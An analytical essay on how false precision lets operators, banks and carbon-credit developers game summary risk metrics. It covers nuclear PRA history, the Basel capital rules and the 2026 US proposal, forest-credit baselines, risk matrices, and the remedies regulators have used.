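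Morris Udall, a congressman who chaired the committee responsible for nuclear regulation, had misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group that included both critics and defenders of the study, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". The group thought a factor of five was too small, though it had no time to calculate a better one.

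Their most striking example concerned the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to work. The study's authors put the chance of failure for one rod at 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If one failure in 100 is a failure of every rod, all three fail 1 time in a million. The authors had no good way to choose, so they multiplied the two answers and took the square root:

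√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion

An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues considered the lower figure absurd and wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". The single figure also hid the millionfold difference between the two starting answers. Lewis and colleagues would have preferred only upper and lower bounds, if these were close enough together to be useful.

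The study also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100, without adding any uncertainty for differences between reactors. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that reduced the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten, but many other reactors did not have this feature in 1975.

Lewis and colleagues defended the use of expert judgment where data were scarce, as long as it was clearly labelled. They also accepted the study's use of lognormal curves for almost all its data, because a poor fit was unlikely to cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. Some readers had mistaken the study's medians for means and so thought that it predicted fewer failures than it did. Lewis and colleagues blamed this on unclear writing, not the statistics.

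In the television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*, on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis repeated that the study had overstated the certainty of its conclusions, but that the group had no reason to think it had overstated or understated the risk. Risk and certainty are harder to separate if the regulator cares about the mean. If 1 in 20,000 is a median and the 95th percentile is five times that, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. If the 95th percentile is 20 times the median, the mean is about 1 in 3,800. An analyst who gets the median right but understates the uncertainty will therefore understate the expected number of accidents.

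Some in the industry thought the study's estimates were too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* compared the Lewis report with two reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. If so, the study overstated both the risk of nuclear power and the precision of its estimates. An Electric Power Research Institute report mentioned in *Realistic Estimates of the Consequences of Nuclear Accident* (1981) was less critical of the error bars, finding that they were perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly.

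The NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings. In a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January, the agency withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it would send the Lewis report to anyone who asked for the summary. It also said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to use the study to compare nuclear power with other risks without also indicating the wide range of uncertainty. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare one design or requirement with another, but not as the main basis for a decision.

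The NRC still supported wider use of PRA, and in reply to a letter later that month it explained that it had not withdrawn its support for the study as a whole.

Ten weeks after the statement, the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core. One accident could not show whether the figure of 1 in 20,000 was wrong. The same figure is the median of recent American PRAs, but Siu and colleagues, who compare the total accident rate for 100 reactors, call the similarity largely coincidental. The recent PRAs include core damage from earthquakes and from fires inside the plant, for which the 1975 study gave no numerical estimate.

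### How long it takes to expose a wrong number

People can get away with false precision for longer when the event is rare. A bank that reports a 99 percent value-at-risk (VaR) should have an exception about once every 100 trading days, so even one year of backtesting provides some evidence. For reactors, the expected wait for one accident is

years = 1 / (number of reactors × CDF)

With 440 reactors, roughly the number in the world, and a CDF of 1 in 100,000, this is 1/(440 × 0.00001), or about 227 years.

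| Reported number | Expected wait for one event |
|---|---|
| One bank's 99 percent VaR | 100 trading days, or about five months |
| CDF of 1 in 10,000, across 440 reactors | 23 years |
| CDF of 1 in 100,000, across 440 reactors | 227 years |
| CDF of 1 in 10 million, across 440 reactors | About 23,000 years |
| CDF of 1 in 100,000, at a single reactor | 100,000 years |

Regulators would detect large errors sooner, but still slowly. Suppose operators report a CDF of 1 in 100,000 for all 440 reactors when the true figure is ten times higher. Regulators would have to wait about 68 years for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one accident. One accident would not prove the operators wrong, because even if they were right, there would be a 26 percent chance of at least one in that time.

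Such a count also tests only the average, and many of the reactors would close or change long before the test was over.

A short record therefore leaves a very wide range of possible values. Siu and colleagues calculate a 90 percent range for the CDF of 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, based on the single American core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. No American plant has had a large release of radioactive material before people nearby had time to take protective action. Their range for the frequency of such a release is 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a factor of 50,000. They warn that the lower end is especially sensitive to their starting mathematical assumptions.

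Analysts can check parts of a PRA much sooner. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates of individual components in PRAs have generally been consistent with operating experience. The NRC also compared estimates from PRAs with estimates from operating records for five types of whole safety system. The estimates were reasonably consistent for four types, and there were too few data to judge the fifth. This is good evidence that the inputs are sound, but it can't show that the analysts have included every important accident. It therefore supports a narrow range for a pump's failure rate much better than a narrow range for the CDF.

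### How false precision helps gaming

If a threshold lies inside an estimate's own margin of error, an operator can often move the estimate across it without making an indefensible assumption. Suppose an operator wants a licence change and calculates that it would raise the CDF by 1.5 in 100,000. The NRC would not normally consider an increase above 1 in 100,000. The operator's analysts go back through the calculation and find ten assumptions that they could reasonably make slightly more favourable. If each lowers the result by 5 percent, the new estimate is

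1.5 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.9 in 100,000

A reviewer who examined each change separately would have little reason to reject it, because the evidence fits the new value as well as the old. The operator has not lied, and the plant's safety has not changed.

The gain depends on everyone treating 1.5 and 0.9 as clearly different. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the original range was 0.5 to 4.5 and the new one is 0.3 to 2.7. These ranges show that the analysts had learned almost nothing new about the risk, but someone who saw only the two single figures would think that the operator had solved the problem.

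The operator could also keep the same median and claim to be more certain. In the earlier example, where the median was 8 in 100,000, reducing the 95th percentile from ten times the median to twice the median would lower the mean from 21 to 8.7 in 100,000, and the plant would meet the goal. This might be harder to detect than a change to the median, since a regulator would need decades of data to show that the range was too narrow.

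A threshold can attract favourable numbers, as the auditors' reports in Gujarat showed, but nobody has shown the same pattern for reactors.

### Why regulators still need a line

Regulators can reply that they have to draw a line somewhere, because an operator either gets permission to change its plant or does not, however uncertain the estimate. A regulator can set a sharp limit without believing that the risk changes sharply there, just as many countries let people vote at 18 without assuming that judgment suddenly improves on that birthday.

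This is a good defence of having a line, but a birthday is easy to verify and a voter cannot change it by choosing different assumptions. Because the NRC treats its boundaries as indicative and also weighs other evidence, an operator gains less from moving its estimate slightly. But the decision then depends more on the judgment of NRC staff, and two similar requests may get different answers.

Requiring wide ranges would not end the gaming either, because a party can also exploit uncertainty. Suppose the goal is again 10 in 100,000 and a plant's median CDF is 20. If the regulator may act only when it is 95 percent sure that the plant misses the goal, the 5th percentile has to be above 10. If the operator reports an uncertainty of a factor of 1.5, the 5th percentile is about 13 and the regulator can act. If the operator reports a factor of three, the 5th percentile falls to about 7 and the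 regulator can't. If the operator instead has to prove that the plant meets the goal, it gains by claiming to be more certain than it is.

Greater uncertainty can even produce a more favourable single number. The 1975 study took the square root of the product of a high and a low estimate for the control rods. An analyst who makes the low estimate 100 times lower therefore makes the result ten times lower, while appearing more cautious about the uncertainty.

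## Rules that make a metric harder to game

A party that can choose both its model and its margin of error will often find a combination that gives the result it wants. Regulators have tried to take away some of these choices, and sometimes the whole calculation, but they have seldom tested whether this works. The Gujarat experiment, which assigned auditors to plants at random, compared its reforms with a control group, but most other remedies are supported only by theory and before-and-after comparisons.

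### Standard formulas and output floors

A regulator can prevent model shopping by making every bank use the same formula. For loans, the formula usually gives each type of borrower a risk weight, a percentage that stands for how risky such lending is. If banks must hold capital equal to 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, then

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

A $100 million loan requires $8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100 percent and $5.2 million at 65 percent. The bank can change the requirement by lending to a different borrower, but not by changing its assumptions.

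The Basel Committee did not want to give up internal models entirely, because they can pick up risks that a general formula misses. Its 2017 reforms added an output floor instead. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas would give:

result that counts = the larger of the model's result and 72.5% × the standard result

Suppose the standard formula requires a bank to hold $100 million of capital, and a model built in good faith requires $80 million. The bank might get the requirement down to $60 million by shopping among models. The floor keeps it at $72.5 million, so shopping among models lowers the requirement by $7.5 million instead of $20 million.

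The floor weakens the incentive to reduce risk as well as the incentive to game the metric. If the honest result is already $60 million, the bank gains nothing by shopping for a lower one, but it also gains nothing by reducing its actual risk unless the standard formula recognises the reduction.

The floor applies to the bank's total, which leaves some room for gaming. If the standard formulas require $100 million each for lending and trading, the floor is $145 million. A bank whose models give $95 million for lending and $50 million for trading meets it exactly, even though its trading figure is half the standard one.

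American regulators estimate that, for credit risk, the nine largest and most international American banks would need $507 billion of capital under their own models and $690 billion under the current standard formula, according to figures reproduced by the law firm Debevoise. Some of the gap may come from favourable modelling and some from a formula that is too harsh on safe borrowers, but the totals don't show how much comes from each.

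### Why expected shortfall replaced value-at-risk

A floor doesn't help with risks that value-at-risk (VaR) ignores. The earlier trade with a 0.5 percent chance each day of losing $500 million, for example, has a 99 percent VaR of zero. Expected shortfall averages the losses on the worst days, which the Basel Committee defines as the worst 2.5 percent. The $500 million loss occupies 0.5 of those 2.5 percentage points. If the trade loses nothing on the other days, then

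expected shortfall = (0.5 × $500 million + 2 × $0) / 2.5 = $100 million

If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99 percent VaR (2.33 standard deviations) is almost equal to the 97.5 percent expected shortfall (2.34). The change therefore matters most for portfolios with rare, very large losses.

Expected shortfall also stops banks from hiding risk by splitting up trades, which can work with VaR. Suppose two independent trades each have a 0.8 percent chance of losing $100 million. Each has a 99 percent VaR of zero. Together they have a 1.6 percent chance of at least one loss, so their combined VaR is $100 million, and a bank could reduce its reported VaR to zero by reporting the trades separately. Their 97.5 percent expected shortfall is $32 million each and $64 million together, so reporting them separately doesn't lower the total.

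But expected shortfall is harder to check. A supervisor can backtest VaR just by counting exceptions, while backtesting expected shortfall requires judging the average size of the losses on about six days a year. If the bank in the first example put the chance of the $500 million loss at 0.25 percent instead of 0.5 percent, its expected shortfall would halve. A year of trading would contain on average 1.25 such losses at the higher probability and about 0.6 at the lower one, so a supervisor could rarely tell from the results which was right. This is one reason the Basel Committee kept VaR for backtesting.

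Backtesting also deters gaming only if the penalty for failing is large enough. Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, studied 19 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2016 and concluded that the penalties were too weak. Penalties made banks only slightly more likely to switch to a model that required more capital, and the models they switched to then performed worse. After American regulators changed their rules in 2013 to capture more market risk, American banks reported less risk and had more exceptions.

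The Basel Committee's latest revisions halve both the penalties, as Sizova warns, and the basic multiplier, which falls from 3 to 1.5. The highest multiplier falls from 4 to 2, so the worst penalty still raises a bank's requirement by a third. In percentage terms, the incentive to report honestly is about as weak as before.

### The American proposal of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators proposed their version of the Basel reforms. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) explains that the largest banks would have to use standard formulas for credit risk and for operational risk, which includes losses from fraud and computer failures. They could still use internal models for market risk, where frequent price data make models easier to calibrate. This division is sensible because supervisors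 can check a trading model's predictions against actual results every day, while loan defaults take years to accumulate.

Expected shortfall would replace VaR for market risk. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bank would need approval to use a model and would apply it one trading desk at a time. Each desk would have to pass backtesting and a test of whether the risk model explains the desk's actual profits and losses. For the first three years, failing the second test would not automatically raise the bank's capital requirement.

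Testing each desk makes it harder to hide a bad model behind good ones. It also lets the bank seek approval only for desks where the model gives a lower figure than the formula. Jones Day advises banks to weigh the costs and benefits desk by desk.

The proposal has no output floor for market risk. The standard formula would instead set a maximum. For a bank that does nothing but trade, and for which the standard formula requires $100 million, the two rules work as follows:

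| Model's result | Requirement with a 72.5% floor | Requirement with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $72.5 million | $40 million |
| $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| $130 million | $130 million | $100 million |

A cap helps honest reporting because a bank that builds a better model and discovers more risk will not have to hold more capital than a bank that never looked. But it lets a bank use the lower of two figures, the model's and the formula's. If each is right on average, with independent errors of 20 percent, the lower one will be about 11 percent too low on average. The cap also limits the penalty for failed backtests. With a cap of $100 million, a bank whose requirement starts at $80 million would have to hold only $100 million at the highest multiplier, instead of about $107 million.

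Michael Barr was the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) argues that rejecting the floor will encourage other countries to do the same and could start a "race to the bottom". In a supporting statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), an official replied that the proposal's biggest departure from the Basel standard is dropping internal models for credit risk, which makes American requirements higher than those of foreign competitors. Both points are correct. The proposal is stricter than the international standard on models for loans and more lenient on models for trading.

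The regulators estimate that the new risk calculations alone would raise the largest banks' main capital requirement by 1.4 percent. When a lower surcharge for the biggest banks and changes to stress tests are included, the requirement would fall by 4.8 percent, or about $42 billion.

The US rules are not yet final. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, expected a vote that month. The Basel Committee's agreed standard includes the floor, but the Committee cannot force any country to adopt it. The EU passed a law in 2024 that phases in the floor by 2030, and the UK's regulator plans to phase it in from 2027. Both postponed their new market risk rules to 2027 or later, partly because they did not know what the United States would do.

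### Letting someone else calculate the number

The main reform in carbon markets is to stop developers from setting their own baselines. Under Verra's new method for forest projects and a similar standard, ART TREES, data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits calculate average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction over five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement because it removes the developer's reference area and the developer's influence over the data.

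But the baseline is still a forecast, and in jurisdictions without a crediting programme, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 percent. These errors would roughly cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random. But suppose ten jurisdictions each lost 1,000 hectares of forest a year in the past, and that without any programme five would now lose 800 and five would lose 1,200. If only the first five join, together they can claim to have saved 1,000 hectares a year without doing anything to reduce deforestation.

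Swinfield and colleagues add that people might try to raise the baseline by clearing more forest before a programme starts, as some refrigerant factories apparently did by increasing their output. Verra's method also lets the baselines of individual projects within a jurisdiction depend on a forecast of where deforestation will occur, and such forecasts caused much of the earlier over-crediting.

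The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own reactor models, so its staff have a second estimate when an operator disputes how serious a fault is. Lochbaum's comparisons suggest that having a second estimate can matter a great deal, though his selection of cases probably exaggerates the gap between the two. The NRC's models use much the same methods as the operators', so they protect better against favourable assumptions than against an accident that nobody in the profession has thought of.

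In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in an imagined recession, and the result affects how much capital the bank must hold. The test works best if banks cannot predict the models' results. A bank that knows the models project a 5 percent loss on one kind of asset and 8 percent on another can switch to the first, even if the two are equally risky.

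*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) opposed publishing the models and scenarios, partly for this reason. The board nevertheless approved the changes in September 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Kyle Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve will ask for public comments on the models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years.

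There is a good case for publishing a regulator's models, since a secret model can contain mistakes that outsiders cannot find, and banks have to raise billions of dollars based on its results. But publication gives banks some of the advantage that carmakers had when they knew the driving cycle in advance. A regulator could publish its methods and past results but keep the next scenario secret. Outsiders could then check the models, though banks could still exploit lasting weaknesses in them.

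### Paying for measured results

Swinfield and colleagues argue that independently set baselines are not enough, and that forest projects should earn credits only after the fact, by comparison with matched controls. A project would then receive no credit for a fall in deforestation that also occurred in the controls. Researchers have tested these methods on simulated landscapes, where they know the true rate of deforestation, and found them reliable.

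Developers would wait no longer for their credits than they do now, because programmes already measure forest loss inside a project before issuing credits. But they would not know in advance what baseline they had to beat, so investors would bear more risk. A single project's result would also be quite uncertain. Buyers could deal with this by spreading their purchases over many projects, or programmes could issue fewer credits than the central estimate supports. Some programmes have already adopted the approach for projects that plant trees or improve the management of existing forests.

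The larger drawback is that projects could sell far fewer credits. If a typical project now sells 4.1 credits at $5 each for every real one, it would have to charge $20.50 per credit to earn the same income from only the real ones. Swinfield and colleagues accept that prices would have to rise.

Matched controls would not end gaming either. A developer that could choose the matching method after seeing the results could pick the one that showed the largest saving. Leakage can also distort the comparison. In the earlier worked example, the project saved 150 hectares a year compared with its control area. If the project also pushes 30 hectares of clearing a year into the control area, the measured saving rises to 180 while the real saving falls to 120.

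This remedy works only when someone can observe the result soon enough to pay for it. It suits forests and stoves but not reactor accidents, which are too rare.

### Smaller steps and longer measurement periods

The American proposals would also reduce the steps in the capital surcharge on banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, from half a percentage point to a tenth. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets can now reduce its required capital by $5 billion by getting just below a threshold. With the smaller steps, the reduction would be $1 billion.

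Several of the figures used to calculate the surcharge are year-end values. A bank can lower such a figure by 30 percent if it cuts the activity by 30 percent in the last days of December and restores it in January. If the regulator used the average of 12 month-end figures, the same cut would lower the figure by 2.5 percent. Barr supports both changes, although he voted against the rest of the surcharge proposal.

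Smaller steps spread the incentive to adjust figures across more banks instead of removing it. A bank far from any old threshold had little reason to adjust its figures, but under the new system almost every bank could gain a little by doing so.

### Using more than one measure

Regulators can also require a party to satisfy two measures with different weaknesses. For example, a bank can face both a risk-based capital requirement and a leverage requirement, which counts all its assets equally, however safe. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets, which its risk weights reduce to $500 billion. If it must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets or 4 percent of its total assets, whichever is larger, it needs $50 billion. If it then finds more favourable risk weights that reduce its risk-weighted assets to $300 billion, the risk-based requirement falls to $30 billion,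 but the bank must still hold $40 billion to meet the leverage requirement.

A leverage requirement would be a poor measure of risk on its own. It requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling company, so a bank could earn more by replacing the bonds with risky loans. Regulators therefore usually set the requirement low enough to act as a backstop.

In late 2025 American regulators reduced the leverage requirement for the largest banks. They estimated that the change cut the banks' total leverage requirement from 99 percent of their total risk-based requirement to 77 percent, and that the figure would be 81 percent with all the 2026 proposals in force. At 81 percent, the banks as a group could lower their risk-based requirement by almost a fifth before the leverage requirement took effect as a backstop. Before the 2025 change, they could have lowered it by only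 about 1 percent.

Supporters of the cut hoped that banks would use the freed capital to trade more US government bonds. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), an opponent replied that banks could just as easily move into other, better-paying activities with low risk-based requirements.

Barr also objects to the plan to let the largest banks calculate their risk-weighted assets in only one way. Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* explains that these banks now have to use both internal models and a standard formula. The stricter result counts, so a bank has to lower both figures to gain anything. Barr says that the standard calculation is relatively simple and that banks could easily continue it.

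Nuclear regulators combine probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) with defence in depth, which requires several independent layers of protection whatever the calculated risk. Defence in depth is valuable mainly because it also protects against accidents that analysts have left out of the PRA. Suppose these unidentified accidents occur once in 100,000 reactor-years and the containment building holds in nine cases out of ten. They then cause a serious release only once in a million reactor-years. An operator cannot avoid paying for the building by recalculating the reactor's core damage frequency.

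The drawback is that some plants will pay for equipment that adds little safety. The layers also have to be independent of each other, which the backup generators at Fukushima were not.

### The costs of stricter rules

Standard formulas are harder to game through modelling, but banks can profit from the formulas' errors. Under the current American formula, almost all loans to companies have a risk weight of 100 percent. A bank can therefore replace a loan to a very safe company with one to a weak company and charge more interest, taking on more risk without having to hold more capital or change any assumptions.

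A regulator can correct this by distinguishing between safe and risky companies, but then someone has to decide which are which. The March proposal would remove internal models for credit risk and give "investment grade" companies a weight of 65 percent. Debevoise points out that banks would still use their own rating systems to decide which companies qualify. Reclassifying a $100 million loan as investment grade would reduce a bank's required capital by $2.8 million at the 8 percent rate.

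A bank would have to use the ratings it reports for its own important decisions, and compare them with outside information every year. If it rated weak borrowers as safe, it would then risk charging them too little interest, which would discourage some gaming. This would not prevent all gaming, since German banks charged borrowers more interest than the borrowers' reported risk seemed to justify.

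A formula can be as falsely precise as a model, and some risks may not fit any formula. Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, doubts that a complex standard formula can measure operational risk accurately, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

A common formula also moves discretion from banks to the people who write the rules, and banks will lobby them. Barr counts more than 20 places where the American proposal is materially weaker than the Basel standard. He concedes that each might be defensible on its own but objects to their combined effect. Debevoise, however, describes the regulators' abandoned 2023 proposal as stricter than the Basel standard required.

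If every bank uses the same formula, they all have an incentive to buy assets whose risk it understates. Banks' internal models have grown more alike over time, so letting banks use their own models does not guarantee much variety. Still, a mistake in one bank's model is less dangerous to the financial system than the same mistake in a rule they all follow.

Strict conditions can also lead banks to stop using models for regulation. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported that reforming the market risk rules along American lines would probably increase the use of models only slightly, on a limited number of desks. Using models less reduces model shopping, but supervisors also learn less from banks' own estimates. Some of the risk may also leave the banks. Sullivan & Cromwell report that the American regulators expect higher requirements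 for trading to move some of it to firms outside the banking rules.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | Model shopping | Risk weights close to the real risks |
| Output floor | Very low results from internal models | A standard formula good enough to serve as a benchmark |
| Expected shortfall | Rare, large losses that VaR ignores | Evidence about rare losses |
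| Calculation by someone with no stake in the result | Favourable data and assumptions | Expert staff and access to the data |
| Random assignment of auditors | Auditors' fear of losing clients | Re-checks, and fees that cover the work |
| Credits against matched controls | Inflated baselines | Similar unprotected areas and a method fixed in advance |
| Smaller steps and yearly averages | Adjustments near thresholds and reporting dates | Frequent measurements |
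| A second measure or layer of protection | Gaming of one measure, and accidents missing from a PRA | Measures or layers that do not fail for the same reason |

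## Whether a gamed number is better than none

The surest way to stop people gaming a summary risk metric is to stop using one. The case for doing so runs as follows:

1. People whose income or freedom depends on a number will game it.
2. Gaming destroys the information in the number.
3. Regulators and the public trust the number anyway.
4. They therefore make worse decisions than they would without it.

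The first three claims are each partly true. The conclusion also depends on what regulators would use instead, and people who make this argument often leave that out.

### How much information survives gaming

Not everyone games a metric. In calm years, banks had fewer exceptions than accurate models would produce, and some American nuclear plant owners have reported a higher core damage frequency (CDF) after revising their models. This is only mildly reassuring, because the evidence of gaming is strongest for banks that were short of capital during a crisis.

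Even a badly biased number can put options in the right order. If every forest project overstated its benefit fourfold, a buyer could still find the best one from the reported figures. The ranking suffers when some projects overstate more than others. Suppose the true benefits and the overstatements are independent and normally distributed, and *r* is the spread of the overstatements divided by the spread of the true benefits. If a buyer compares two projects, the chance that the one with the higher reported figure is really better is

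1/2 + arcsin(1/√(1 + *r*²)) / π

| *r* | Chance of picking the better project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 58% |

A coin toss would be right half the time, so the information declines gradually. It can disappear much faster if the worst performers game the most. Suppose one bank has a true value-at-risk (VaR) of $10 million and reports it honestly. Another has a true VaR of $12 million but is short of capital, so it looks for a model that gives a figure 23 percent too low. It reports about $9.2 million and looks safer than the first bank.

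Before the financial crisis, regulators in most countries relied on the risk-weighted capital ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) compared it with the leverage ratio, which ignores how risky the assets are, using a sample of about 100 banks with assets above $100 billion. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government help. The leverage ratios of those 37 banks were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a significant difference, but their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors'.

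Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor. These banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. Haldane and Madouros also suggest that risk weights may work better for simpler banks.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, ran a similar test using simple thresholds and data on 76 large banks. They found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better in North America and the leverage ratio did so elsewhere. So in both studies, the ratio regulators outside North America had relied on longest did worst there, and the leverage ratio did worse where regulators had already used it. That fits Goodhart's law, but the studies cover the same crisis and probably many of the same banks, and Buckmann and colleagues accept that risks may have differed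 between regions.

Even if gaming ruined the risk-weighted ratio, the measure that outperformed it was also a number. Haldane and Madouros argued for simpler metrics, not for abandoning metrics. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights. By 2012, a large bank's models could have several million parameters, often estimated from data that did not cover a full crisis cycle. With so little data, a complex model tends to fit noise. In a simulation of asset prices, a model with the correct structure needed more than 400 years of daily data to outperform a much simpler one. Aikman and colleagues (2021) likewise found that simple methods are more likely to outperform complex ones when data are limited and extreme events are relatively common.

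Because banks can game a leverage requirement too, Haldane and Madouros wanted regulators to give the leverage and risk-weighted ratios more equal weight. Buckmann and colleagues found some support for using several measures. To catch 85 percent of the failures with the leverage ratio alone, a regulator would have had to set the minimum at 5 percent. If it also used the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding, a leverage minimum of 4.15 percent would have been enough. The combination also gave fewer false alarms than any single measure when the aim was to catch more than 80 percent of failures. Some of that advantage is automatic, because three thresholds chosen with hindsight will always fit past failures at least as well as one.

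### Whether people trust the number too much

A bad number does the most harm when it replaces something better. Suppose 20 of 100 plants are unsafe. Inspectors can identify 12 of them, and a gamed metric flags 8. A regulator that acts on both will find at least 12, though it may also raise more false alarms. It will find only 8 if it trusts the metric enough to dismiss its inspectors.

Power's *The Audit Society* explains why an organisation might make that mistake. It describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, which Power traces to political demands. The subtitle, "Rituals of Verification", refers to the worry that auditors can reassure people without finding anything out. The idea has been very influential, though Maltby rejects it in *There is no such thing as audit society*.

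Gujarat's pollution audits were close to a ritual when plants chose and paid their own auditors, and they became far more accurate once that arrangement ended. The incentives caused the problem in that case, so a regulator could fix it without giving up audits.

People also ignore numbers. The JPMorgan office that welcomed a model that halved its VaR also dismissed the measure that showed the danger. Trusting numbers selectively like this is worse than trusting them all equally, because people then accept the numbers that are most likely to be too favourable.

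In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) puts much of the blame on the demand for a single answer. The article summarises 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. Together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies, so an official could justify almost any choice by citing a peer-reviewed study.

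Stirling recommends that experts present several reasonable interpretations, each with its assumptions, and explain why they disagree. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee does something like this when it sets a single interest rate but reports its members' contrasting recommendations and their reasons. When Stirling and colleagues mapped experts' views on genetically modified crops in this way, civil servants said the results would be "absolutely no use" for policy, although the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, liked them.

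The evidence for this remedy is mostly Stirling's own experience of a few committees. A minister given five interpretations can still pick the convenient one, but other people can see the four the minister passed over. They could not see those alternatives if the committee had negotiated a single figure in private.

### What judgement without numbers looks like

American reactor safety had no overall risk number before 1975. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission instead required designers to protect a plant against a list of "credible" accidents. The list included loss of outside power but not a meteor strike. Engineers judged which accidents were credible without calculating their probabilities.

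The approach produced many sensible safety features but left experts with a mistaken picture of the risk. Apostolakis (2003) recalls in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* that they thought severe core damage was extremely unlikely and would be catastrophic if it happened. The Reactor Safety Study calculated that such damage was much more likely than that, and that its consequences would often be less than catastrophic.

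A company can game a judgement like this by persuading people that an accident isn't credible. Tokyo Electric Power did roughly that with the tsunami risk at Fukushima. Investigators could later show what the company had known because someone there had calculated how high a tsunami could be. If its engineers had only described the danger as "remote", investigators would have had much less evidence.

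Many organisations use a compromise called a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings for frequency and severity into a priority such as "medium" or "high". *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. It also used an example about fuel leaks, repeated in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), to show that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

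Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose a matrix classifies a hazard as "frequent" if it occurs more than once in ten years, and "occasional" if it occurs less often than that but more than once in 100 years. It classifies losses between $1 million and $10 million as "moderate".

| | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 9% | $9 million | $810,000 | Occasional, moderate: medium |
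| Hazard B | 11% | $1.1 million | $121,000 | Frequent, moderate: high |

The matrix ranks hazard B above hazard A, although A has almost seven times the expected loss. A manager who wants to avoid a "high" rating for B can call it "occasional", and a reviewer will have no calculation to check. *Risk matrices*, a paper from the University of Ballarat, lists justifying a proposal as a common use of matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, concedes that people with an agenda can produce misleading ratings, but thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating.

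Numbers give critics more evidence to work with. JPMorgan's investigators found the faulty formula because it was in a spreadsheet, and researchers could trace part of the carbon over-crediting because developers had published maps of their reference areas. This advantage shrinks if the calculation is secret or runs to 10,000 pages, as the Leibstadt risk assessment does.

### How risk assessment has found weak points

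The best defence of nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is its record of finding dangers that other methods missed. The Reactor Safety Study identified small leaks of cooling water and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Both occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a valve stuck open and let water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, describes PRA as "dead" after the agency disowned the study's summary, until the accident revived it two months later.

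The study had not predicted that particular accident, and its warning did not prevent it. But it had pointed to the right kind of problem, even though its error bounds were much too narrow. It also found an important path that traditional analysis had overlooked, by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building.

Apostolakis gives two examples from outside nuclear power. Engineers using a traditional method had put 106 of 313 possible failure scenarios for the space shuttle's auxiliary power units on a critical list. A quantitative assessment found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the probability that these units would cause the loss of the crew or vehicle, and that two of the 20 were not on the list. At Tooele in Utah, where the US Army was building an incinerator for chemical weapons, an assessment found that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock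 leading to a furnace, so the builders added a vent.

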